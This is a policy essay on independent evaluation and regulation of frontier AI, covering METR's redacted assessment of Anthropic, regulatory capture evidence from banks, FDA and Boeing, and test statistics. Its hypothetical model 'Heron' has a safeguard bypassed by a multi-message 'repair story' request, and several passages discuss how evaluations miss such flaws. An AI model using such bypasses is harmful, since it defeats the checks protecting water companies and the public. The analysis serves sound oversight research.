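METR's staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and examined internal data on computation, staffing, benchmark scores and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. So METR had far better documents than most government testers but less contact with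 the newest models than UK AISI had in 2025.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis for the estimate | Current speed compared with the earlier period |
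|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including private evidence | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but was much less sure of this.

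Access to Anthropic's private documents revealed details that readers of the public ones could not have known. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate but less informative than "about two" would have been.

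That difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

An evaluator can find flaws in a company's reasoning even without such deep access. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample and the wording of its questions. Officials could review a safety case in the same way if they knew the science well enough to recognise such flaws.

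The November assessment is less useful to everyone else, because Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as an attempt to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down.

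Readers can therefore see the benchmark analyses, which allow for anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. They can't see much of what persuaded METR to estimate about a doubling, so anyone who doubts that figure has no way to check it. Anthropic also cancelled a planned examination of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. A government inspector with a legal right to the data could have continued the examination.

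Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evidence about the risk of AI escaping human control should be public because nobody has a settled way to measure that risk. Readers can accept an auditor's short verdict on a company because accountants have agreed on how to reach it. AI evaluators are still working out their methods, and other researchers can't correct those methods without seeing them.

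Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for keeping some of the information secret because it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The first reason is much easier to defend than the second. A compromise would be to give officials everything and publish a redacted version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests Congress should demand the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary. Congress could then judge whether the redactions hid anything that should affect the law.

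Companies do not always redact outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Anthropic had the right to veto or cut the review but removed nothing. However, the review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. An evaluator with deeper access sees more that the company needs to keep confidential, so deep access may often produce the reports that readers are least able to check.

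### What outsiders can check from published documents

Disclosure laws allow a different kind of check, because anyone can read a company's safety framework and assess it. A 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues shows how much readers can learn this way. It gave 12 companies' frameworks a median score of 18%.

Stelling and colleagues scored AI companies' safety frameworks in four areas. A company that matched the best rival on each criterion would have scored only 39% on how it measures and judges risk, the area where thoroughness matters most. That was the lowest of the four areas, and the equivalent score for governance was 75%. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

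Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. Their frameworks concentrate on familiar categories, such as hacking and biological weapons. A reader of Northgate's framework might notice that it committed the company only to a fixed list of tests, and could warn that the tests would miss flaws outside the list. But the reader could not learn from the document that the repair story would work on Heron.

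Readers can also see who inside the company is supposed to catch mistakes. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Some companies measured risk partly by comparison with competitors. If every company did that, they could all lower their standards together and each still claim to be no riskier than the rest.

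A legislature could require developers to publish the number of attempts, the computing budget and the model versions behind each result. Outsiders could then see that a reassuring score came from a test with a 2.5-million-token limit. They would still have to trust that the developer ran the test as described.

After release, outsiders can test the model too. Anthropic finds that public schemes that pay people to report flaws bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at complex attacks that need deep technical knowledge. An outside researcher found Heron's flaw this way, but only after customers had used the model for four months.

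### Does close supervision reduce risk?

Finding flaws is useful only if it reduces harm. Nobody can yet measure whether it does for frontier AI, but economists have done so for banks. American banks must follow detailed rules about capital and lending, and government examiners also visit them, read their files and press their managers to change risky practices. Economists can estimate what the examiners add by comparing banks that face similar rules but receive different amounts of attention from examiners.

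Examiners spend more time on banks in trouble, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful even if it helped. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using differences between the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. Records of supervisors' hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A bank that would be unremarkable in New York may be among the five largest in a district with smaller banks, where supervisors will watch it more closely.

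Hirtle and her colleagues matched these top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that close review need not hold companies back.

The study was observational, though, and managers at a region's most prominent banks could be cautious for other reasons, such as attention from local newspapers and investors. It also measured supervision in hours, so it can't show which of the supervisors' activities helped.

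Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied what happened when supervision suddenly weakened. In 1983 the regulator of American savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved one of its district offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Roughly three-quarters of the supervisory staff did not move, and the number of examinations in the district fell by about a third over the next two years, while the federal rules stayed the same.

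After the office moved and lost examiners, associations in its district took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. This is probably the best evidence that written rules do less when too few people check compliance. The office moved for reasons unrelated to how risky the associations were, so growing risk is unlikely to have caused the loss of examiners.

It was an extreme case, however. Many savings and loan associations were already close to insolvency, and because the government insured their deposits, their owners could gamble with little left to lose. The region also had an oil and property boom and then a crash, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate. A well-financed AI developer has more to lose, but an AI testing centre with a small staff could still lose much of its expertise almost as quickly if a few companies hired its best people.

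Neither study shows whether examiners should choose what to look at or follow a fixed schedule. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). For about half of the 960 factories in the sample, the regulator doubled the rate of inspections and had to assign the extra visits at random. Officials inspected the other factories at the usual rate, going wherever they thought best.

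Factories that received the extra visits complied only slightly more often, apparently because random inspections found fewer of the worst polluters than inspections the officials chose themselves. Duflo and colleagues used the results to model how the regulator chose its targets, and estimated that an inspection chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. Half the factories got less than one visit a year, while those that officials suspected of being dirtiest might get ten.

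The threefold figure comes from the model and depends on its assumptions. The experiment also concerned discretion over whom to inspect, since the law already set the pollution limits. It supports letting AI officials decide which models and dangers to examine, but it doesn't show that they should decide how much risk is acceptable.

All three studies concern regulators with legal powers over the companies they inspected. A bank that ignored its examiners could expect formal orders, and Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down. UK AISI can be as thorough as these regulators but has no such powers, so the benefits may not fully carry over to voluntary testing.

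Duflo and colleagues also found that Gujarat's officials had poor information about which factories polluted most, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. AI officials are likely to have the same problem when a developer releases several models in a year and officials have time to examine only one. Disclosure rules could help them choose which model to examine. Northgate's incident reports and test results might show that Heron was much better at hacking than the company's other models and that nobody had tested it with harmful requests spread over several messages, although they would not reveal the repair story.

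## Whether the reviewer stays independent

Officials who can choose which models to examine can also choose to go easy on a company. On day 27, Northgate's reviewers had to decide whether a safeguard that might still fail almost 6% of the time was good enough. They might say yes because they believe it, because a minister wants Northgate to succeed, because one of them hopes to work there, because Northgate supplied most of the evidence, or because after weeks of meetings they see the problem the way its engineers do. An outsider who reads only the verdict can't tell which reasons led to it.

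### How regulators come to favour an industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an organised industry can obtain rules that suit it by supplying politicians with the votes and money they need. The public bears the cost, but each person loses too little to spend time opposing the rules. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier loads, while states where trucks competed closely with railways tended to allow lighter ones. Stigler's explanation concerns how legislators write rules, not how inspectors apply them, so it is at least as much a warning about laws like California's as about government testing.

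The prospect of a job can also influence a reviewer. An official who hopes to work in the industry has a reason not to annoy it, even if no company has offered anything. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. But officials can learn from their former colleagues' careers that companies reward leniency, so no explicit agreement is needed.

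A regulator may also depend on the company for information. Northgate decides which internal results to share and, if access is voluntary, whether to offer its next model for testing. Testers who publish a harsh finding about Heron might never get to test its successor.

The last route is a shared outlook, which the law professor James Kwak called "cultural capture" in 2013. Kwak thought financial regulators had adopted bankers' views partly because they identified with bankers, respected their status and moved in the same social circles. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption and the Revolving Door* (2014) distinguishes this from the influence of a possible future job. An official who sincerely shares the industry's beliefs isn't trading favors for personal gain, so laws against corruption don't help.

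| Route | How it might help Northgate | Does close contact strengthen it? | Does it also shape fixed rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political support | A minister tells the testers not to delay a national success | Not much | Yes, when legislators negotiate the text |
| Jobs | The lead tester hopes to join Northgate next year | Yes, since the tester can impress a particular employer | Yes, through the officials and legislative staff who draft them |
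| Information | Testers fear losing access to the next model | Yes, especially when access is voluntary | Yes, if only companies can tell legislators what is technically possible |
| Shared outlook | Testers accept 6% because everyone they talk to considers it normal | Yes | Yes, though opponents can argue against a public bill |

Fixed rules therefore don't prevent capture, but they change who benefits and how visible it is. If Northgate persuades a legislature to weaken a rule, every developer benefits, possibly for years, but the change is public, as it was in New York. Only Northgate benefits when it persuades reviewers to overlook a flaw, but the public may never find out.

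### What nursing home inspectors thought, and what they did

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) used data from Australian nursing home inspectors to test whether an inspector's career predicts capture. It found that identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' problems in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness are separate attitudes, though people tend to lump them together.

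Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. But previous jobs did not predict whether inspectors identified with the industry or sympathised with the homes. Inspectors who hoped to move into the industry were more likely to do both.

Neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how strictly they enforced the rules. An inspector can evidently sympathise with a manager and still record the violation. This is somewhat reassuring for an AI testing centre that recruits from AI companies. But an AI tester has to judge whether uncertain evidence amounts to a danger, which may give sympathy more room to affect the decision.

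Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency. This could make an agency more lenient even if nobody in it changed their mind. Suppose a testing centre starts with 15 tough and 15 lenient testers, and each year 30% of the tough ones and 10% of the lenient ones leave. If new recruits are half tough and half lenient, the tough share will eventually fall from half to a quarter.

### The same bank, two examiners

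A regulator's leniency is hard to prove, because a company with good ratings may simply be well run. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem by studying American banks that state and federal examiners visit in turn, usually 12 or 18 months apart. Both apply the same rules and use the same scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. The visits alternate on a set schedule, so federal examiners shouldn't systematically arrive when a bank is in worse shape.

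From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in the score for management quality, probably the part of the rating where examiners have the most discretion.

The leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient than federal examiners had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay the money the government lent them during the financial crisis. These comparisons between states are weaker evidence than the comparison within each bank, because states differ in many other ways.

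An early version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues' 2012 working paper, partly attributed state examiners' leniency to capture by the industry. By 2013 they had found no support for the idea that corruption, including the hope of a job in banking, caused it. State examiners appeared to worry more about the local economy, and local unemployment had the largest effect of the explanations tested. The examiners also had less money and fewer skilled staff.

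The state regulators' association, CSBS (2012), had already objected to the early version. It explained that state and federal examiners share their findings and often work together, so a rating rarely belongs to one agency alone. It also rejected the assumption that the harsher rating must be right, and pointed out that federal supervisors had never classed any of the largest bailed-out banks as a problem. These objections are reasonable, but close coordination should have made the two sets of ratings more alike, so it cannot easily explain why they differed.

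If Agarwal and colleagues are right about the cause, an official can favour a company without wanting anything from it. A state examiner may be lenient for fear that a downgrade will cost local jobs. Similarly, a national testing centre whose government wants the country's AI companies to stay ahead of China's might pass Heron out of patriotism.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

The Indian state of Gujarat makes highly polluting factories commission an environmental audit every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, which is how most auditing works worldwide. Everyone involved knew the results were unreliable. Factories could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, often less than taking the measurements would have cost.

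Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of proper measurements.
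- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would look plausible. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones reduced it the most.

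Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to the old system attracting dishonest people. We can't tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most, because the regulator introduced them together, although Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped on its own.

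This is probably the strongest evidence available on how to keep a reviewer honest, and it bears directly on the White House accord, under which AI companies hire their own auditors. But a regulator would find it harder to prove that an AI auditor had been lenient, or to pay one for accuracy. An engineer can check an auditor's chimney reading by taking another sample, whereas two honest teams could examine Heron for a month and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

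### Biogen's Alzheimer's drug

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment, after an independent analysis suggested they would fail. Biogen thought further analysis of the data showed some benefit. That June, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse the data in a joint working group.

In the following year, the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the report of an 18-month investigation by staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. The true total is unknown because the FDA kept no clear record of its informal contacts. Its staff did not always follow the agency's procedures for recording meetings.

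In late 2020 the FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. FDA staff asked Biogen to move an agency-drafted paragraph into the company's section. The document did not adequately present the doubts of the FDA's statisticians. Even so, none of the 11 advisers recommended approval.

The FDA then switched to accelerated approval, which allowed it to rely on the drug's effect on plaque in the brain instead of evidence that patients got better. It considered this route for three weeks and never asked the advisers about it. In June 2021 it approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, though Biogen had tested it only in people with early symptoms. A month later the FDA narrowed the approval. Three of the advisers resigned in protest.

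An internal FDA review was less critical, concluding that the contacts before Biogen's application were appropriate given how badly patients needed new treatments. But it acknowledged that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint document had been a mistake. The congressional findings don't show that anyone at the FDA acted for money or a job. Officials who had spent a year looking for a benefit in the data may have sincerely believed they had found one.

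Iterative review of AI carries the same risk. UK AISI's weekly meetings with OpenAI improved the safeguards, but testers who help design a filter may become reluctant to conclude that it doesn't work. Neither the FDA's legal power to refuse approval nor its expert advisers, whom it could overrule, protected it from this.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates part of the work to employees of the manufacturer. These authorised representatives act for the agency but remain on the company's payroll. They know the aircraft far better than a government inspector could, and the agency doesn't have to hire thousands of engineers.

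The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigative report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed Boeing's faulty engineering assumptions and lack of openness, together with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture.

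The committee documented several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to the aviation publication BJTonline. One representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency, and the design did not change enough. Boeing also did not disclose a simulator test in which its pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee called Boeing's silence inexcusable but acknowledged that no rule required it to disclose the result.

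Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft had complied with the agency's regulations. An aircraft could apparently satisfy the rules and still be unsafe, so the case is evidence against written rules as well as delegated review. A fixed duty to disclose bad test results would have improved the reviewers' work.

Evaluators embedded at AI companies would be in a similar position to Boeing's representatives if the developer paid them or could end their contracts. If one of them discovered Heron's repair story, whether the government heard about it should not depend on the evaluator's courage, so the law could require evaluators to report serious flaws directly to officials. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a useful test for independence: the evaluator is neither paid by the company nor answerable to it, even when working inside its building.

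### Industry influence on AI policy and testing

Research on capture in AI still consists mostly of informed opinion. In 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems politicians consider, and 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The interviews help identify where to look for capture, but they don't measure how often companies succeed.

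Most of these channels affect how laws are written more than how models are tested, while jobs and information matter more for testing. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American testing centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre in April 2026, but gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was still joining.

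A former employee of an AI company may go easy on old colleagues, or may know especially well where they cut corners. The Australian nursing home study suggests paying more attention to where testers hope to work next. A centre with about 30 staff would struggle to find enough qualified people who had never worked for a developer and never wanted to.

Control of information can also limit independence after the testing is over, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment showed.

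The NSA has a different problem, because its director both sets the classified standard for which models Executive Order 14409 covers and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. If the standard missed an important kind of attack, the same agency would apply it and judge the result. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may have its own reasons for wanting early access to a model that is good at hacking.

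The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards and models first and that government agencies keep the final decision. These centres usually can't take outside work, so they would not depend on developers for money. They would still depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and would choose the assessors. The proposal therefore handles pressure from industry better than pressure from the government.

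### Pressure from the government itself

A president is entitled to make policy, including on whether to accept a 6% failure rate in exchange for an earlier launch. That decision is partly political, and voters can punish a politician who makes it badly. But the failure rate itself is a matter of fact, and testing would serve little purpose if a politician could make testers report 6% when they had measured 15%.

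CAISSI moved closer to the White House in the autumn of 2026. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two White House officials had already been helping to manage the centre for six months, at the Commerce Secretary's invitation. In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISSI staff would also report informally to a White House office.

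ABC News reports that critics fear the White House could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs more money because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It needs more influence because nobody in the government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on its findings, and even an independent centre is not much use if everyone ignores it.

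No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. But the centre no longer publishes its research, so outsiders would be unlikely to find out. According to CNN, its staff at one point had to stop communicating with the public and meeting with other agencies. The centre's leadership is also unstable. Fall resigned within months, and the head of its parent institute is now filling in. An acting director whom the administration could replace at any time is badly placed to resist it.

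Companies can also bypass the testers and go to senior officials. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models in 2026, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. A year earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI signed an agreement to work with the testing institute while Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was threatening the institute's future, a conflict of interest covered in Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). The institute survived, and nothing suggests that it treated xAI leniently, but testers shouldn't have to examine a model whose owner might be able to close their office.

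Political pressure can also come from another country. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The request may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld models from the institute in September. Although Washington did not control the institute, British testers in practice needed its consent to test American models before release.

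Fixed rules offer some protection here. A private request from officials in Washington could not have excused a developer from California's requirement to publish a report. A government can still decline to enforce a rule, and Congress could override the state's law, but outsiders would notice either more easily than a phone call about a test.

### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite knew the friendly relations they recommended could lead to capture. As a remedy, they proposed adding a public interest group, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the officials. Other groups could compete for the place, so one that became too comfortable might lose it.

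For Heron, the third party might represent water companies, which would suffer if the repair story worked. It could ask why officials were willing to accept a 6% failure rate, and it could insist on more attempts.

The biggest difficulty is secrecy. Northgate would not want outsiders to see its trade secrets, and the government could not show classified material to people without security clearances. Officials could clear a few representatives, but those people might come to share the outlook of the officials and engineers they met every week. A hostile group could also make the company less candid, and candor is one of the main benefits of close review.

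Biogen's case gives modest support to the idea. The FDA began its internal review after the consumer group Public Citizen complained in two letters about the collaboration. Public Citizen had no seat in the working group and no power over the outcome, and the FDA still approved the drug. If Public Citizen had been in the working group a year earlier, it would at least have objected to the joint briefing document before the agency wrote it.

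### Moving reviewers around, and limiting their next jobs

An agency can rotate its staff so that nobody works with the same company for too long. But close review is useful because testers get to know the company, and new testers have to learn how it works and whom they can trust. Under its old, corrupt audit system, Gujarat barred auditors from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Rotation did little good, because each new auditor depended on factories for work just as much as the last one had.

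An AI testing centre could keep the same technical team and rotate only the person who signs the final assessment. That person would have no friends at Northgate and would not have helped design the filter, but could still question the people who knew it best.

The law article *Revolving Doors* (2021) describes cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before joining a company they regulated, as among the most common remedies. Makkai and Braithwaite doubted that broad restrictions on moving between regulator and industry were worthwhile, because career history explained so little about enforcement. De Chiara and Schwarz accept that banning these moves could stop this kind of capture, but warn of other inefficiencies. They think it can be better to allow moves on conditions that depend on what the official reported about the company.

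A total ban would be especially damaging in AI, where much of a researcher's knowledge might be out of date after two years away from the industry. A narrower rule would stop a tester from negotiating for a job with Northgate while reviewing Heron, and from joining the company for perhaps six months afterwards. Testers who came from a developer could also sell their shares in it and stay out of decisions about its models for a time. These measures would remove the most obvious reasons for leniency, though they wouldn't change how testers think.

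### Paying reviewers from a common fund

Gujarat's experiment is a good reason to separate the auditor's income from the company's approval. The government could collect a fee from every large developer, put the money in a common fund and assign the auditors itself. At the invented price of $500,000 per review used earlier, 30 reviews a year would cost $15 million, one and a half times CAISI's current budget. If five developers split this equally, each would pay $3 million.

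A common fund alone would not catch an auditor who did poor work. Gujarat also repeated 20% of readings, which works best when an auditor submits many reports. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and inspectors independently recheck each with a 20% probability, they have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of rechecking at least one. If the auditor falsifies only one, the chance is 20%. AI auditors will produce few reports, each about a model that might cause enormous harm, so a regulator would need to recheck a much larger share, perhaps all of them.

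The fund would also need protection from politicians. If a minister could withhold the money after an unwelcome finding, the auditors would still be under pressure from whoever pays them. A legislature could fix the fee by law and spread payments over several years.

### Publishing decisions and adding a second reviewer

If officials publish their decisions, outsiders can see whether they treat companies alike. A useful record would list what the testers examined, how serious the flaws were, whether the company fixed them and who made the final decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also record any warning given before the decision and name whoever overrode it. An independent supervisor would see the full record, and the public would get a summary.

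There is little direct evidence that publication prevents capture, though Biogen's case shows that investigation is much harder without a record. Congressional staff worked through more than 500,000 pages and still could not establish how often the FDA and Biogen had talked. Publication might make officials too cautious, since the public would blame them for approving a dangerous model but would hardly notice if they delayed a safe one.

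A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses or ignores. The bank study offers some evidence on whether the two should work at the same time or take turns. Until the mid-1990s, American state and federal examiners both oversaw a bank in every period. Then they began alternating, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient. When reviewers alternate, the lenient one can undo the strict one's work at the next visit. Banks also tidied up their accounts a little before a federal examination.

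For AI, this favours having two teams examine the same model at the same time and requiring officials to explain in writing if they side with the more lenient team. The teams should have different employers and funders, because two offices that answer to the same minister might both give in to the same pressure.

CAISI and UK AISI could be such a pair. But the dispute over access showed that one government can shut out the other's testers just by asking companies not to cooperate. The British Parliament could reduce that risk by making early access a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. A developer asked by Washington to refuse access would then have to choose between defying that request and staying out of the British market.

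## Whether either approach suits catastrophic risk

Two teams with different employers could examine Heron at the same time, report honestly and still miss the repair story. Regulators of most products can tolerate such misses because they can learn from accidents. Air travel became very safe largely because investigators worked out why aircraft crashed and regulators then changed the requirements. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, regulators would learn what to change only after a loss that nobody could undo.

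In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared safety regulation with the threat of lawsuits. Lawsuits have the advantage when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and they cost less because courts get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims might never manage to sue it.

There are strong reasons to use both liability and regulation for frontier AI. Liability makes use of developers' knowledge, since they know the most about their models. But a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and investigators might never learn which model had helped an attacker, so there is also a case for regulation. That case gets stronger as the possible harm grows, because the company can pay for a smaller share of the damage while officials know no less than before. Shavell thought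 the best policy would often combine liability and regulation.

Officials also have few past cases to learn from. Insurers can price house fires because thousands happen every year, but they have no such record for pandemics that AI helped to cause. Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that a UN panel of 40 scientists concluded in July 2026 that nobody can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

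### Escalating after the damage

The enforcement pyramid relies on second chances, and the repeated game that supports it assumes everyone survives a round in which the company cheats. Suppose instead that each evasion has a probability h of causing a catastrophe. If it doesn't, officials detect the evasion with probability q. The chance that the catastrophe comes before the first detection is

h / (h + (1 − h)q)

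The table uses an invented value of 1% for h. The last column is for a company that ignores a warning letter after the first detection and a fine after the second, and reforms only at the third.

| Chance of detecting each evasion | Chance of catastrophe before the first detection | Chance of catastrophe before the third |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 25% |

Those figures are for one company. If five companies behaved this way and officials caught half of all evasions, there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one company would cause a catastrophe before officials had sent it its first letter.

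Threatening a harsher penalty helps only up to a point, because a company can't lose more than its future is worth. In the earlier example, a patient company valued all its future compliance at 15 units, so officials couldn't take away more than that, even if the evasion could do the public 15,000 units of harm.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to start at the base of the pyramid in nearly all cases. Braithwaite later applied this presumption even to a company that ran a nuclear power plant unsafely. He thought officials should try dialogue first unless they had a compelling reason not to, such as a gunman who had killed one hostage and was threatening another. *Smart Regulation*, a 1998 book by Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky, rejects gradual escalation where the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, because the plant might explode before officials worked out how far to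 escalate. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British scholars of regulation, agreed in 2008 that officials facing such risks may need to go straight to the upper levels.

The critics are right about the disaster itself, but a regulator can start with strict controls without being hostile. It can require a company to get permission before doing something dangerous and still discuss the application politely, as Braithwaite would like. Officials don't have to wait for a breach before refusing permission, because a refusal doesn't punish anyone for past conduct.

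The pyramid also still works for lesser failures. At a hazardous plant these include missed inspections and disabled alarms, and at Northgate they might include incomplete test records or slow responses to security alerts. Such failures happen often enough for officials to learn from them, and companies can usually fix them. Officials who wait for a disaster before escalating will have ignored most of the evidence they could have acted on.

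### What a thousand clean tests can prove

Testing is the obvious way to decide whether to give permission. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that testers can't rule out at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly

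p = 3/n

After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The last column shows how many failures each upper limit would allow in a million real attempts of the same kind.

| Clean attempts in testing | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures possible in a million real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
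| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could also be zero, but testers can't tell a perfect safeguard from one that would fail 3,000 times, and a single failure might be the catastrophe. In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument about software for aircraft and nuclear plants, concluding that testing alone could not show it was as reliable as its users needed.

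Real tests are weaker still, because the attempts are rarely independent. Testers might produce 1,000 requests by rewording ten basic stories 100 times each. If a filter blocks one version of a story, it will probably block most of the others. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of attempts,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each story and ρ measures how closely their results match, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 attempts are worth only about 20, and the failure rate could be as high as 15%.

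Attackers don't choose their requests at random either. Someone who discovers the repair story can use it every time and post it online. A million uses of Heron might then include no successful attacks in one month and thousands in the next.

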